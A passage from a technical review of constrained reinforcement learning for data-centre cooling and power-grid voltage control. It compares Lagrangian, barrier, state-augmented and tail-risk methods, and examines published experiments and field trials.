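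All of these bounds except the 2026 result depend on a finite list of states, and the algorithms count visits to each one. A hall with ten temperature sensors, each rounded to 20 levels, has about 10 trillion states. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the damped multiplier approach to problems in which a limited set of features describes the states. It also improves the rate for small problems: halving the error of the final policy takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with about 16,000 times under the 2024 analysis. The experiment used an artificial problem, so the practical benefit for a plant is unknown.

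### Checking each update in advance

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every new policy within the budget. It uses data from the current policy π to predict the cost of a candidate π′, and looks for a candidate that satisfies

J_c(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A_c(s, a)] ≤ d

The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra violation that results if the controller takes action a in state s and then returns to policy π. The average covers the states that π visits and the actions that π′ would take there. Another condition limits to δ the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ.

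The prediction is inexact because π′ will visit different states. A policy that runs the hall slightly warmer spends more time in warm states, about which the data contain little. The resulting error is at most

√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of π′, in absolute value, in any state. If the prediction meets the budget, the true cost can exceed it by no more than this amount, apart from sampling error.

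The bound is weak for long tasks. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it permits an excess of 140, although the discounted total can't exceed 100 if the cost per step is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, it permits an excess of about 1.3, and the maximum total is 10. The condition also can't prevent violations at the start. If a random initial policy is far over the limit, one update may not be enough to reach a compliant policy.

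Stooke and colleagues report that CPO requires a slow search at each update and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier comparison on simulated robots. Achiam, who co-wrote the CPO paper, also co-wrote that assessment.

### Penalties that begin before the limit

A barrier method penalizes a policy as its cost approaches the budget, before any violation occurs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, combine a barrier with the cost prediction used in CPO. If g is the predicted cost minus the budget, the penalty is

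−(1/τ) · log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²

and a straight line with slope τ when g is higher. With τ = 5, the slope is 0.2 when the policy is 1 unit below the budget and 2 when it is 0.1 below. It reaches 5 at 0.04 below the budget and stays there.

In the two-setting plant, this barrier gives light cooling on 20% of days. The average violation cost is 0.8, below the budget of 1, and the saving is 6.8 instead of 7. The curved penalty also removes the tie that makes a fixed weight unreliable in this plant. A higher τ moves the solution closer to the budget and reduces the lost saving. But past the limit, the barrier is a linear penalty with weight τ. If τ were 0.5, below the shadow price of 1, the plant would use light cooling every day.

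Yang and colleagues also give the controller a bonus for exploring near the boundary. The bonus depends on the absolute size of an action's effect on the violation cost, so an action that sharply raises the cost can receive as large a bonus as one that sharply lowers it.

The tests used four simulated robots with speed limits and six random seeds. The table compares the method with a standard Lagrangian method and an older barrier method called IPO. Each entry gives the average return, then the average cost.

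| Robot | Cost limit | New barrier method | Lagrangian method | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342; 239 | 1,307; 259 | 1,096; 247 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,572; 313 | 2,785; 295 | 3,138; 344 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752; 449 | 3,444; 467 | 3,966; 505 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747; 432 | 3,303; 515 | 3,835; 476 |

The new method met all four limits on average. Of the six comparison methods, only EPO did the same, and its returns were lower. IPO exceeded the limit on three robots, so an early penalty doesn't guarantee compliance.

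These are average costs per episode and don't show how much violation accumulated during training. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that their method accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods and that the gap grows without limit. If compliance at one time can't offset a violation at another, the gap can grow this way only if the Lagrangian method never stops violating the constraint. The damped methods above are designed to stop violating it.

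Stooke and colleagues raise a more general difficulty with barrier methods, which usually assume that the starting policy already complies. An ordinary logarithmic barrier is undefined above the budget. The straight-line extension fixes this, but the method gives no more protection than a reward penalty until the policy becomes compliant.

### Keeping training violations out of a real plant

The usual response is to train in a simulator, where overheating a hall does no damage. The total violation during training then hardly matters, and the designer can concentrate on the policy that will go into service. The safety of that policy depends on how accurately the simulator models the plant. If the simulated hall runs 0.5 °C cooler than the real one, a policy that learned to hold 26.8 °C will hold 27.3 °C in the plant. The controller also can't learn about a fan failure that the simulator doesn't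 model. If it continues to learn in service, its exploration can cause violations again.

Training on logged data avoids new violations too, since the algorithm learns only from what operators have already done. But careful operators leave few records of overheating. If the log covers chilled-water temperatures from 7 to 10 °C, the algorithm has no direct evidence of what happens at 14 °C, and it may predict large savings there without accounting for the risk of overheating. Keeping the policy close to past settings reduces this danger, but it also rules out savings from settings the operators never tried.

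Training with tightened limits can prevent violations caused by exploration noise and small simulator errors. Müller and colleagues (2024) note that a small shift in the constraint thresholds turns approximate compliance in most episodes into strict compliance in most episodes. In the cooling plant, training to a 26 °C ceiling leaves a one-degree margin, but this uses more energy every day and doesn't protect the hall from a failure that adds three degrees.

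Some limits can be checked for every action, even during training. *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a network chooses some of the actions and the rest follow from equations such as a grid's power balance. A solver then adjusts the actions to meet the remaining limits. One test problem is a simulated grid with batteries. The method needs explicit formulas that link the current state and action to each limit. It can cover a limit on the next state only if the designer can predict that state exactly, which an uncertain heat load prevents.

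During a supervised start-up, an operator or the existing controller takes over when the plant approaches a limit. This resembles the known safe policy in the theory, except that the takeover happens mid-episode and must take effect in time. If the hall can warm by 0.2 °C a minute and extra cooling takes five minutes to act, the takeover must begin at least 1 °C below the ceiling. A fallback that worked in mild weather may also fail in a heat wave. If training doesn't count takeovers against the policy being trained, that policy can learn to run the hall close to the limit and rely on the fallback to prevent breaches. If supervisors then remove the fallback, they will be relying on a policy that has never had to keep the hall cool without it.

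## What violations remain after deployment

After training, the designer usually installs only the policy, a network that turns sensor readings into settings. Its weights no longer change, and the multiplier λ is no longer used. A controller trained with a learned multiplier is then the same kind of program as one trained with a fixed penalty. Both still respond to a hot reading as they learned to. But if the hall starts to exceed its ceiling more often than it did in training, nothing increases the penalty for a violation, and the controller keeps responding to readings in the same way.

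### A feeder that meets its budget with one bus out of band

Suppose a controller manages the voltages at 30 buses on a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood. The permitted band is 10% either side of nominal. The violation cost for each hour is the sum of how far each bus's voltage lies outside the band. The designer limits the daily total to 0.08 per unit, which averages about 0.0001 per unit for each bus and hour.

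The bus at the far end of the feeder is at 0.88 per unit from six until ten every evening. That is 0.02 below the band for four hours, or 0.08 per-unit hours a day. All the other buses stay in band, so the feeder meets its budget exactly, with only 4 of its 720 bus-hours in violation. But customers at the last bus have low voltage for 168 ten-minute intervals a week, and the European standard allows about 50.

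Training tends to concentrate violations at particular buses and hours. A single multiplier penalizes each unit of excess equally at every bus and hour, so the policy with the best combined score allows violations where they most improve the rest of the score. On a feeder, this is likely to happen at the bus that is hardest to support, during the hour of heaviest load. A reward penalty with a single weight has the same effect.

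Averages over episodes hide violations too. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car to reach goals while keeping its average cost per episode below 25. With an ordinary Lagrangian method, the average was 19.2, but 29.2% of episodes exceeded 25, and those episodes averaged 48.1. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found a similar pattern on a double pendulum with deterministic physics, where the Lagrangian policies met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

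The simplest correction for the feeder is to give each bus its own budget and multiplier. If each bus may use a thirtieth of the total, the last bus is 30 times over its budget, and its multiplier rises until the controller supports it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried a version of this on a harder driving task, splitting one cost into three: entering hazard zones, touching vases and moving them. With a limit of 15 on each, the car's return was 14.15 and its total cost was 12.45, compared with 12.5 and 17.2 for the single-cost version. They tried several combinations of limits, so the comparison is only indicative.

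Setting a separate average limit for each bus still permits rare, widespread violations. If all 30 buses fall 0.02 below the voltage band for eight hours on one day in 100, the total violation that day is 4.8, but the long-run daily average is only 0.048, and every bus stays within its share of the limit.

### A multiplier for every state

A designer can go further and require that no violation follows from any state the plant visits. Let F(s) be the expected discounted total of violations from state s onwards. The requirement is F(s) ≤ 0 for every s, and since violation costs are never negative, that means no violations at all. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses a network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state, and updates it towards

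λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + ρ·F(s))

where ρ also sets the strength of a quadratic penalty. On the feeder, λ(s) would rise for evenings with heavy load and stay near zero at midday, so the policy would not have to be cautious all day to fix the evening.

The method first computes the updated multiplier values and then fits the network to them, as in ordinary supervised learning, to damp the oscillations of earlier multiplier networks. On eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, it had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight methods. The oscillations grew when the researchers replaced the fitting step with the usual gradient update. Around an obstacle, the learned multipliers rose with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

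The convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy, that the violations are a convex one, and that the networks can represent any function exactly. In the experiments, the researchers relaxed the limit from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a state with a 10% chance of a violation on the next step, and no chance of one after that, would still meet the relaxed limit.

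The multiplier network doesn't influence the frozen policy's actions either. An operator could keep it running to warn of risky states, since a high λ(s) marks a state that was hard to keep safe in training.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

Another approach gives the controller a running account of how much violation it has left. Sootla and colleagues add a number z to the state. It starts at the budget d and changes at every step:

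zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

With γ = 1, as in the experiments, z is the budget minus the violations so far. While z is at least zero, each step incurs the normal task cost. Once z is negative, each step incurs a fixed cost n instead. As n grows without limit, the best policy keeps total violations within the budget in every episode, provided some policy can. The budget then caps each day's violations rather than their average.

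The plant can also go on computing z from its meters after deployment, so a frozen policy that has learned to act conservatively at low z will do so in the afternoon if the morning used up much of the budget. The designer can change the budget later by starting z at a different value. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, and the policies worked at the budgets of 40 and 80 used in testing.

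On a simulated pendulum, the method kept every test episode within the budget with each of three learning algorithms. The Lagrangian versions of those algorithms all exceeded the budget in some episodes. On harder navigation tasks, the method still exceeded the budget in a few episodes. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced such outliers on the double pendulum, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems in training.

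The method has two weaknesses for infrastructure. Each limit needs its own budget tracked in the state, so 30 buses add 30 numbers, and Sootla and colleagues did not test several limits at once. The fixed penalty n also gives the controller no reason to limit the damage once the budget is used up, because for the rest of the episode a hall one degree over its temperature limit receives the same penalty as a hall ten degrees over.

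Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) avoid the second problem in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. They also track the total so far, but when an episode goes over its limit, they subtract a weight λ from the score for each unit of violation, so further violations still lower the score. In one version, they penalize only the part of the total above the limit. They prove that this version also solves a constrained problem in which the average excess above the limit is at most G/λ, where G is the difference in return between the best unrestricted policy and the best policy that never exceeds the limit. If G is 20 units of energy a day, a weight of 100 keeps the average excess to 0.2 or less.

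Because compliant episodes incur no penalty, the necessary weight can be smaller than in a Lagrangian method, which penalizes every unit. In a small example with three routes, a weight of 1.1 was enough, compared with 2.6 for the Lagrangian. But λ is again a fixed weight that someone has to choose, and G is unknown before training. One of Jiang and colleagues' algorithms starts with a high weight and reduces it by 5% whenever all recent episodes have complied.

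### Limits on the worst days

A tail-risk constraint limits the average over the worst days instead of the average over all days. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst share q of days, it requires

min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/q } ≤ d

where C is the day's total violation cost and ν is a threshold that the minimization chooses. Plants A and B in the first section have the same average number of hot hours, A through rare day-long failures and B through frequent single hours. Over the worst 5% of days, A averages 4.8 hot hours and B averages 1, so a limit of 2 rejects A and accepts B.

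Tail averages are hard to estimate because they depend on few days, only three or four per year of operation when q = 1%. Sootla and colleagues used a CVaR constraint to approximate a limit on every episode. This approach failed on a robot-arm task. On two navigation tasks it was fairly competitive but still left a significant number of episodes over the budget.

A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits how often a day goes over budget but not by how much. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on over-budget episodes satisfies such a constraint. If each of those episodes incurs a fixed penalty K, an optimal policy's expected penalty cannot exceed the return G it gains by going over budget, so the probability of going over is at most G/K. With G = 20 and K = 2,000, that is 1%. Su and colleagues consider methods based on chance constraints underexplored in power systems.

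Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the average excess, E[max(0, C − b)], where C is an episode's cost and b is a budget that the operator can change after training. They combine a running total in the state with a multiplier that depends on b. In the driving task with a budget of 25, this method reduced the share of episodes over budget from 29.2% to 9.4%, and the average cost of those episodes from 48.1 to 31.4. The return fell from 36.7 to 33.3. A version trained for that budget alone exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes, with a return of 30.1. The researchers have no optimality guarantee for the method, and they had to permit a small excess in training because no policy can have an average excess below zero.

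None of these tail limits would catch the low bus if applied to the feeder's total, because every day on the feeder is the same and the worst days are no worse than the average. The table applies each requirement to the feeder, with a budget of 0.08 where one is needed.

| Requirement | One bus low every evening | All buses low on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the feeder's total | Allowed | Allowed |
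| Separate average for each bus | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Cap on each day's total | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Average total over the worst 5% of days | Allowed | Ruled out |
| No violation from any state | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A daily cap on each bus would rule out both, so the designer's choice of what to add together matters as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Multipliers that keep adapting in service

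*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* keeps a multiplier running after training. Its policy reads a record of its own recent episodes, so it can adjust to a new task while its weights stay fixed. A second output of the network predicts the immediate violation cost ĉ(a) of each action a, and the controller changes its action probabilities to

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ·ĉ(a))

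If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a multiplier λ of 2 reduces the probability of the second from 50% to about 12%. λ starts at zero and the usual update changes it after every episode, so the first episode runs without any correction.

The researchers compared this with the same kind of policy without a multiplier on five simulated tasks. The policy with the multiplier had a lower average cost on all five and a lower final return on four. The return fell most, by about 18%, on a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit. There, the share of episodes over budget dropped from 35.6% to 18.4%, but those episodes went over by about 12 instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes didn't change. Part of the improvement came from the retrained network. With λ held at zero, the new policy went over budget in only 21% of episodes, and its average excess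 was smaller than when λ could change.

The method does not guarantee that the plant will meet its budget. It also accounts for costs only one step ahead, so a larger λ would not reduce the chance of a fan setting that overheats a hall 20 minutes later. A designer could train the second output to predict later violations too, but the method would then depend on predictions about a plant that may have changed. An adaptive multiplier corrects only what the budget measures. On the feeder, each day's cost equals the budget, so λ would never change and the voltage at the last bus would stay low.

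### When the plant changes

A CMDP's budget applies to the weather, demand and equipment in the training data. Suppose evening demand on the feeder grows by 20%, the voltage drop along the line grows in proportion, and the frozen policy makes the same choices. The voltage at the last bus then falls from 0.88 to 0.856 per unit, and the daily violation cost more than doubles, from 0.08 to 0.176.

A change in topology can do more harm. When an operator opens one switch and closes another after a fault, the feeder may receive its power from the opposite end. The bus that used to be the weakest is then close to the source, and a setting that supported its voltage may push it above the allowed band. If the policy doesn't receive the switch positions as input, it can distinguish the two arrangements only by their effect on the voltages. Su and colleagues list topology changes among the open challenges.

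None of the methods described so far can detect a violation hidden by a sensor error. If a thermometer reads 0.5 °C low, a hall at 27.4 °C appears to be at 26.9 °C. The recorded violation cost is zero, so an adaptive multiplier doesn't rise and a running budget doesn't fall. Only an independent sensor or a physical inspection would reveal the error.

There is little field evidence on these failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. It also warns that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulation results, and concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

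### When no action meets the limit

If no setting can keep the hall at or below 27 °C during a heat wave, a program that accepts only compliant settings has none to send to the plant. A program that uses a penalty can still rank the settings, in an order that depends on the penalty's weight.

| Setting | Hall temperature | Energy | Score, w = 10 | Score, w = 30 | Score, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
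| Low | 29 °C | 100 | **−120** | −160 | −200 |
| Medium | 28.5 °C | 110 | −125 | **−155** | −185 |
| High | 28 °C | 130 | −140 | −160 | **−180** |

Each weight leads to a different setting. An operator who sees the ceiling as a hard limit would almost certainly want the coolest hall, however much energy it uses, and only the largest weight leads to that setting. A designer who uses a hard limit can write that preference as a fallback rule. If no setting complies, the controller chooses the one with the smallest violation and compares energy use only to break ties. Other fallbacks return control to the previous controller or shut down some of the computers.

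When there are several limits, the rule must also specify which one to relax first. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) builds such an order into the reward for an Australian university's chillers. Experts rank the limits by how serious a violation would be, and the program checks them in that order. The controller receives a large negative reward until it meets each one, and energy use has the lowest priority. The study calls these limits hard constraints, although the reward enforces them during training.

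### What commercial cooling deployments did

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented live trial. Researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane used a reinforcement learning program to control the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program chose 12 settings, including temperature targets and which equipment to run.

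The team divided the limits into two groups instead of using a reward penalty or a learned multiplier. They knew that small violations of some limits were acceptable, but they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. They also judged it impossible to guarantee a hard limit on future sensor readings. They therefore required the 59 limits on actions to hold without exception, but not the 24 limits on readings such as temperatures.

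At each step, the program generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach. The program discarded any combination whose average prediction plus a margin broke a limit. The margin was larger when the networks disagreed. The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for uncertainty, and occasionally tried another to gather data.

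The building's management system ran its own safety checks, could change the learned controller's settings before passing them to the equipment, and could switch back to the existing rule-based controller. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller also handed control back to those rules when it had no safe action.

Some action limits depended on values that the facility managers had chosen, and certain combinations of these values left no permitted action. The engineers then had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. The managers could easily recognize a violation, but nobody had ever asked them to write every limit as a formula. Some limits on readings also turned out to be too tight. Both the learned controller and the existing rules violated them, and the team revised them during the trial.

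Each trial lasted three months, with the two controllers alternating daily. The learned controller saved 9% of energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. It kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load high, because the equipment was already running near its capacity. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so they provide little evidence about violations in a heat wave.

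The team retrained this controller's networks every day on all the data collected so far, which helped the controller adapt to changes such as dirt building up in the chillers. Temperature sensor readings also drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Luo and colleagues report that the controller learned to compensate for some miscalibration. They could not measure how much each safeguard contributed, because testing the controller without one would have taken too long.

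Newer reports give fewer details about operating limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a controller trained on logged data and installed in a working data centre. It also cites a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control, which plans with an explicit model of the plant instead of learning a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts only the two trials by Luo and colleagues as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

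*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooled computers, proposes a more gradual introduction. The plan is to add guardrails in simulation and then test the controller on a small physical rig. Next, the controller would run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where operators would compare its settings with the existing controller's without applying them. After that, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal an obviously wrong setting but not how the hall would respond to a plausible one, so violations that build up slowly would first appear in the supervised stage.

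## Comparisons on power grids

A learned multiplier acts as a penalty weight at any given moment, so a constrained controller can do better than a penalty controller on a grid for reasons other than the constraint. The researchers may have chosen a poor fixed weight for the penalty controller, measured violations differently for the two, or trained one more successfully.

### What a fair comparison needs

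Testing a single penalty weight reveals little about penalties in general. A fair comparison uses several weights and reports the objective and the violations separately, so that readers can see whether the constrained controller achieves something that no weight did. It also gives both controllers the same observations, actions and measure of violations. The results should show which buses or lines broke their limits and by how much, because an average over a feeder can hide one bus whose voltage is always too low. A conventional optimizer, which calculates settings from a model of the network, is a useful reference because its results show how good the objective can get and whether any controller could have avoided violations altogether.

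Each method also needs several training runs. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same Lagrangian controller five times on data from the East China grid, changing only the random seed. The controller adjusts power plants after the loss of a high-voltage direct-current link and must keep the flows on 49 key connections within their limits. In 20,000 test cases, two of the trained controllers left no overloads, while the other three left 16, 68 and 86. With only one run per method, researchers could easily mistake variation of this size for a difference between methods. The experiment doesn't compare constraints with penalties, because every controller had both a multiplier and a reward that subtracts the squared overload.

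### Fixed weights against an augmented Lagrangian

*Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (Chen, 2024) comes closest to passing these checks. Volt/VAR control means regulating voltage by adjusting reactive power. The controller sets three inverters and one compensator (a device that supplies or absorbs reactive power) on a simulated 33-bus network, and four inverters and one compensator on a 69-bus network. The objective is to reduce power losses while keeping every voltage within 5% of nominal.

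The constrained controller combines an augmented Lagrangian with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses past experience and rewards some randomness in its actions. Chen compared it with two standard algorithms, SAC and DDPG, each with penalty weights of 0.5 and 5. Chen trained all of them on 200 days of 15-minute data and tested them on ten further days. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over three seeds.

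| Controller | 33 buses: loss (MW) | 33 buses: violation (per unit) | 69 buses: loss (MW) | 69 buses: violation (per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, w = 0.5 | 0.0492 | 0.0041 | 0.0621 | 0.0157 |
| DDPG, w = 5 | 0.0631 | 0.0019 | 0.1216 | 0.0093 |
| SAC, w = 0.5 | 0.0661 | 0.0174 | 0.1480 | 0.0226 |
| SAC, w = 5 | 0.0802 | 0.0033 | 0.1219 | 0.0098 |
| SAC with augmented Lagrangian | 0.0426 | 0.0003 | 0.0501 | 0.0004 |
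| Conventional optimizer | 0.0439 | 0 | 0.0343 | 0 |

The constrained controller has lower losses and smaller violations than every penalty controller on both networks. A poor choice of penalty weight can't explain this. A weight that is too low should give low losses and large violations, and a weight that is too high should give high losses and small violations. Because the constrained controller did better on both measures, it would also have scored higher on the penalty controllers' own rewards, whatever the weight. The penalty controllers therefore either did not find the best policy for their reward or found one that worked poorly on the test days. On the 69-bus network, SAC had higher losses at the lower weight, although lowering the weight should reduce losses.

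All the learned controllers used networks of the same size, so SAC with a fixed penalty could have represented the better policy. Chen's multiplier starts at zero, which may have helped by letting the controller learn the task first, as Spoor and colleagues suggested for their navigation tasks. If so, the advantage comes from changing the weight during training, and a designer could get a similar effect by raising a penalty weight on a schedule.

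The optimizer had an accurate network model and met every voltage limit, so the violations in the other rows were avoidable. On the 33-bus network, the constrained controller's losses were slightly lower than the optimizer's. A small voltage violation can allow lower losses, and the optimizer may also have stopped at a local optimum. On the 69-bus network, the constrained controller lost 46% more power than the optimizer, a large gap for a result Chen describes as close to the theoretical optimum.

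Chen gives only one violation figure per controller and network. If that figure is the total excess over all buses, averaged over time, then 0.0003 could mean a total excess of 0.03 per unit in about ten of the 960 test steps, or 0.0003 per unit in every step. The published formulas are also inconsistent. Chen defines the violation cost with a minus sign but treats positive values as violations, and adds the quadratic term to an objective that the policy maximizes, which would reward missing the budget. These are probably misprints, but because of them readers cannot check exactly what each controller optimized.

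Another test used ten separate controllers on a 118-bus network. The violation was again small, at 0.0007 per unit, but Chen did not train a penalty controller for comparison.

### When the two methods measure voltage differently

*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (Qu, Ma and Wu, 2024) uses the multi-agent simulator for which Wang and colleagues designed their voltage barrier functions. Each solar inverter has its own controller, which receives data only from the part of the network around it. Voltage must again stay within 5% of nominal, and each test day has 480 three-minute steps. The main measure is the share of steps in which every bus meets this limit.

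| Network | Solar inverters | Constrained controllers | Best penalty controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 6 | About 100% | About 92% |
| 141 buses | 22 | About 100% | About 90% |
| 322 buses | 38 | About 90% | About 75% |

On the largest network, the constrained controllers leave at least one bus outside the band for about 2.4 hours a day, compared with 6 hours for the penalty controllers. Qu and colleagues also report the share of buses outside the band and how far the worst bus is outside it, which most studies leave out. The constrained controllers had the smallest share of buses outside the band on the largest network. They used slightly more reactive power on the smallest network and similar amounts elsewhere. Results on the largest network varied widely between seeds, and Qu and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used.

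The penalty controllers used a single weight on reactive power, 0.1, for all three networks. The researchers took it from earlier work and acknowledge that choosing it well requires experience. The later study of barrier shapes on this simulator used a weight of 0.01 for the 141-bus network. The heavier weight discourages a controller from using reactive power to support voltage, so it may explain some of the gap on that network.

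The two groups of controllers also received different information about voltage. The penalty-based controllers received an L1 penalty, the distance from nominal voltage averaged over all buses. The constrained controllers received a violation cost of 0 if all buses were in the voltage band, 0.5 if at least 90% were, and 1 otherwise.

Qu and colleagues tested how much the choice of cost matters by changing it while keeping the multiplier method. When the cost was the average distance from nominal, which the penalty controllers also used, the constrained controllers did poorly on the 141-bus network but almost as well as with the original cost on the 322-bus one. When the cost was 1 whenever any bus left the band, they succeeded on the smallest network but failed on the other two, where the learned multiplier could not make up for the uninformative cost. The original cost may explain most of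 the constrained controllers' advantage on the 141-bus network, but the study can't confirm this because no penalty controller received that cost.

The stated budget doesn't explain the near-perfect results on the two smaller networks. The researchers rescaled the cost to run from −1 to 1 and set the budget at −0.5. If the rescaling is linear, the budget permits an average cost of 0.25 before rescaling, which a controller could reach by leaving a few buses outside the band in half of all steps. A fully converged multiplier method would normally use the whole allowance, but the controllers on these two networks stayed far below it.

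Replacing a hand-set multiplier with a learned one was not enough on its own, because the learned multiplier also needed accurate cost estimates. Qu and colleagues trained one network to predict long-run violations and guide the policy, and another to predict the immediate cost and adjust the multiplier. When they used the long-run prediction for both purposes, the controllers kept voltages in the band partway through training but later stopped doing so, which the researchers attribute to overly optimistic predictions. They describe this weaker version as similar to the method in *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020), which treats a fixed penalty as a multiplier that the designer sets by hand.

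The study does not include a conventional optimizer for comparison. Qu and colleagues suspect that no controller could keep every bus in the largest network within the voltage band all day, and an optimizer with a full network model could have tested this.

### The same algorithm with and without a multiplier

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) compares soft actor-critic (SAC) with a version of SAC that adds a learned multiplier. Using the same base algorithm removes many of the other differences between methods. The network is a modified 13-node test feeder with solar generation in PowerGym. The controller switches capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, and sets the active and reactive power of batteries. Voltages must stay within 5% of nominal.

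Their own method also corrects unsafe actions during training. Before each action takes effect, a program simulates the resulting voltages. If any voltage would leave the band, the program tries switching a capacitor, then changes the batteries' reactive power, then their active power. The controller learns to imitate the corrected action and receives a lower reward for the rejected one. The researchers call this human guidance, although the program stands in for the human. They switched the corrections off for the final test of 50 days with 24 steps each.

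| Training method | Power loss (kW) | Voltage readings outside the band | Largest deviation from nominal (per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.0 | 2.82% | 0.075 |
| SAC | 5.0 | 0.49% | 0.058 |
| SAC with multiplier | 5.4 | 0.41% | 0.061 |
| Rule-based corrections, no multiplier | 5.6 | 0.36% | 0.057 |
| SAC with multiplier and corrections | 4.4 | 0% | 0.049 |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 45,600 readings, or 38 per step. That would mean 222 readings outside the band for SAC and 185 for the version with a multiplier. The difference of 37 is less than one step's readings, so a few bad hours could explain it. The version with a multiplier also had 8% higher losses, and its worst voltage was slightly further from nominal. A somewhat higher fixed weight could also have reduced violations and increased losses. Akter and Nazaripouya report neither the penalty weight in the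 SAC baseline nor the number of training runs, so the result is weak evidence for learning the multiplier.

Corrections seem to have helped more than the multiplier. The rule-based version, which adjusts only reactive power, had fewer voltage readings outside the band than the multiplier alone, and the combined method had none. But during training the combined method had access to simulated voltages for each proposed action, which plain SAC and SAC with a multiplier lacked, so its advantage may come from this information about which actions were safe. Its fifty days without a violation are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 6% of days. The study did not compare these methods with a conventional optimizer, although the correction program relies on the network model that one would need.

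### Voltage recovery after a fault

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, trained controllers to disconnect customers' load after a short circuit, under the same recovery standard as Hossain and colleagues. The grid has 39 buses and ten generators. At each step, a controller can disconnect up to 20% of the load at each of three buses. They trained the controllers on nine fault scenarios, using an algorithm that randomly changes the policy network and moves towards the changes that score best.

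The ordinary controller's reward already penalized low voltage and, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, included a large fixed penalty for late recovery. The constrained version added a multiplier that doubled after any training round with a violation and halved otherwise. A third version added a fixed-weight barrier term to the reward.

After a fault lasting 0.15 seconds at one bus, the ordinary controller failed to restore voltage to 0.9 per unit within half a second at three of the four monitored buses. Two of those buses also missed the target of 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. Both modified controllers met the standard at all four buses. Vu and colleagues report similar improvements for a fault at a bus outside the training set.

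Since the barrier version is itself a reward penalty with a fixed weight, the experiment doesn't show that a learned multiplier was necessary. It suggests that the original penalty was too weak or had the wrong shape. Vu and colleagues show voltage curves for individual faults but don't report how much load each controller disconnected. Disconnecting more customers usually helps voltage recover, so the safer controllers may have achieved their results by disconnecting more of them. The results also don't show how much performance would change with another random seed.

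Neither formula measures violations the way an operator would want. The constraint limits the average of a score that is positive inside the limits and negative outside, so time inside the limits can offset violations. In the final phase of recovery, the score is 0.025 when the worst bus is at 1.0 per unit and about −0.011 when it is at 0.93, so one step at 1.0 offsets two steps at 0.93. The multiplier's update rule reduces this problem because it reacts to any violation in a round, whatever the average. But the score is highest at 1.225 per unit, far above a normal operating voltage, so the multiplier also encourages the controller to push voltages too high.

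The barrier adds 1/(V − 0.95)² for each bus in the same phase. This penalty is 10,000 at 0.94 per unit but only 400 at 0.90, so the larger violation is penalized less. Vu and colleagues argue that voltages will almost surely not cross the limit because the penalty becomes infinite there. In a simulation with discrete time steps, however, a voltage can move from above the limit to below it between steps without ever being exactly on it.

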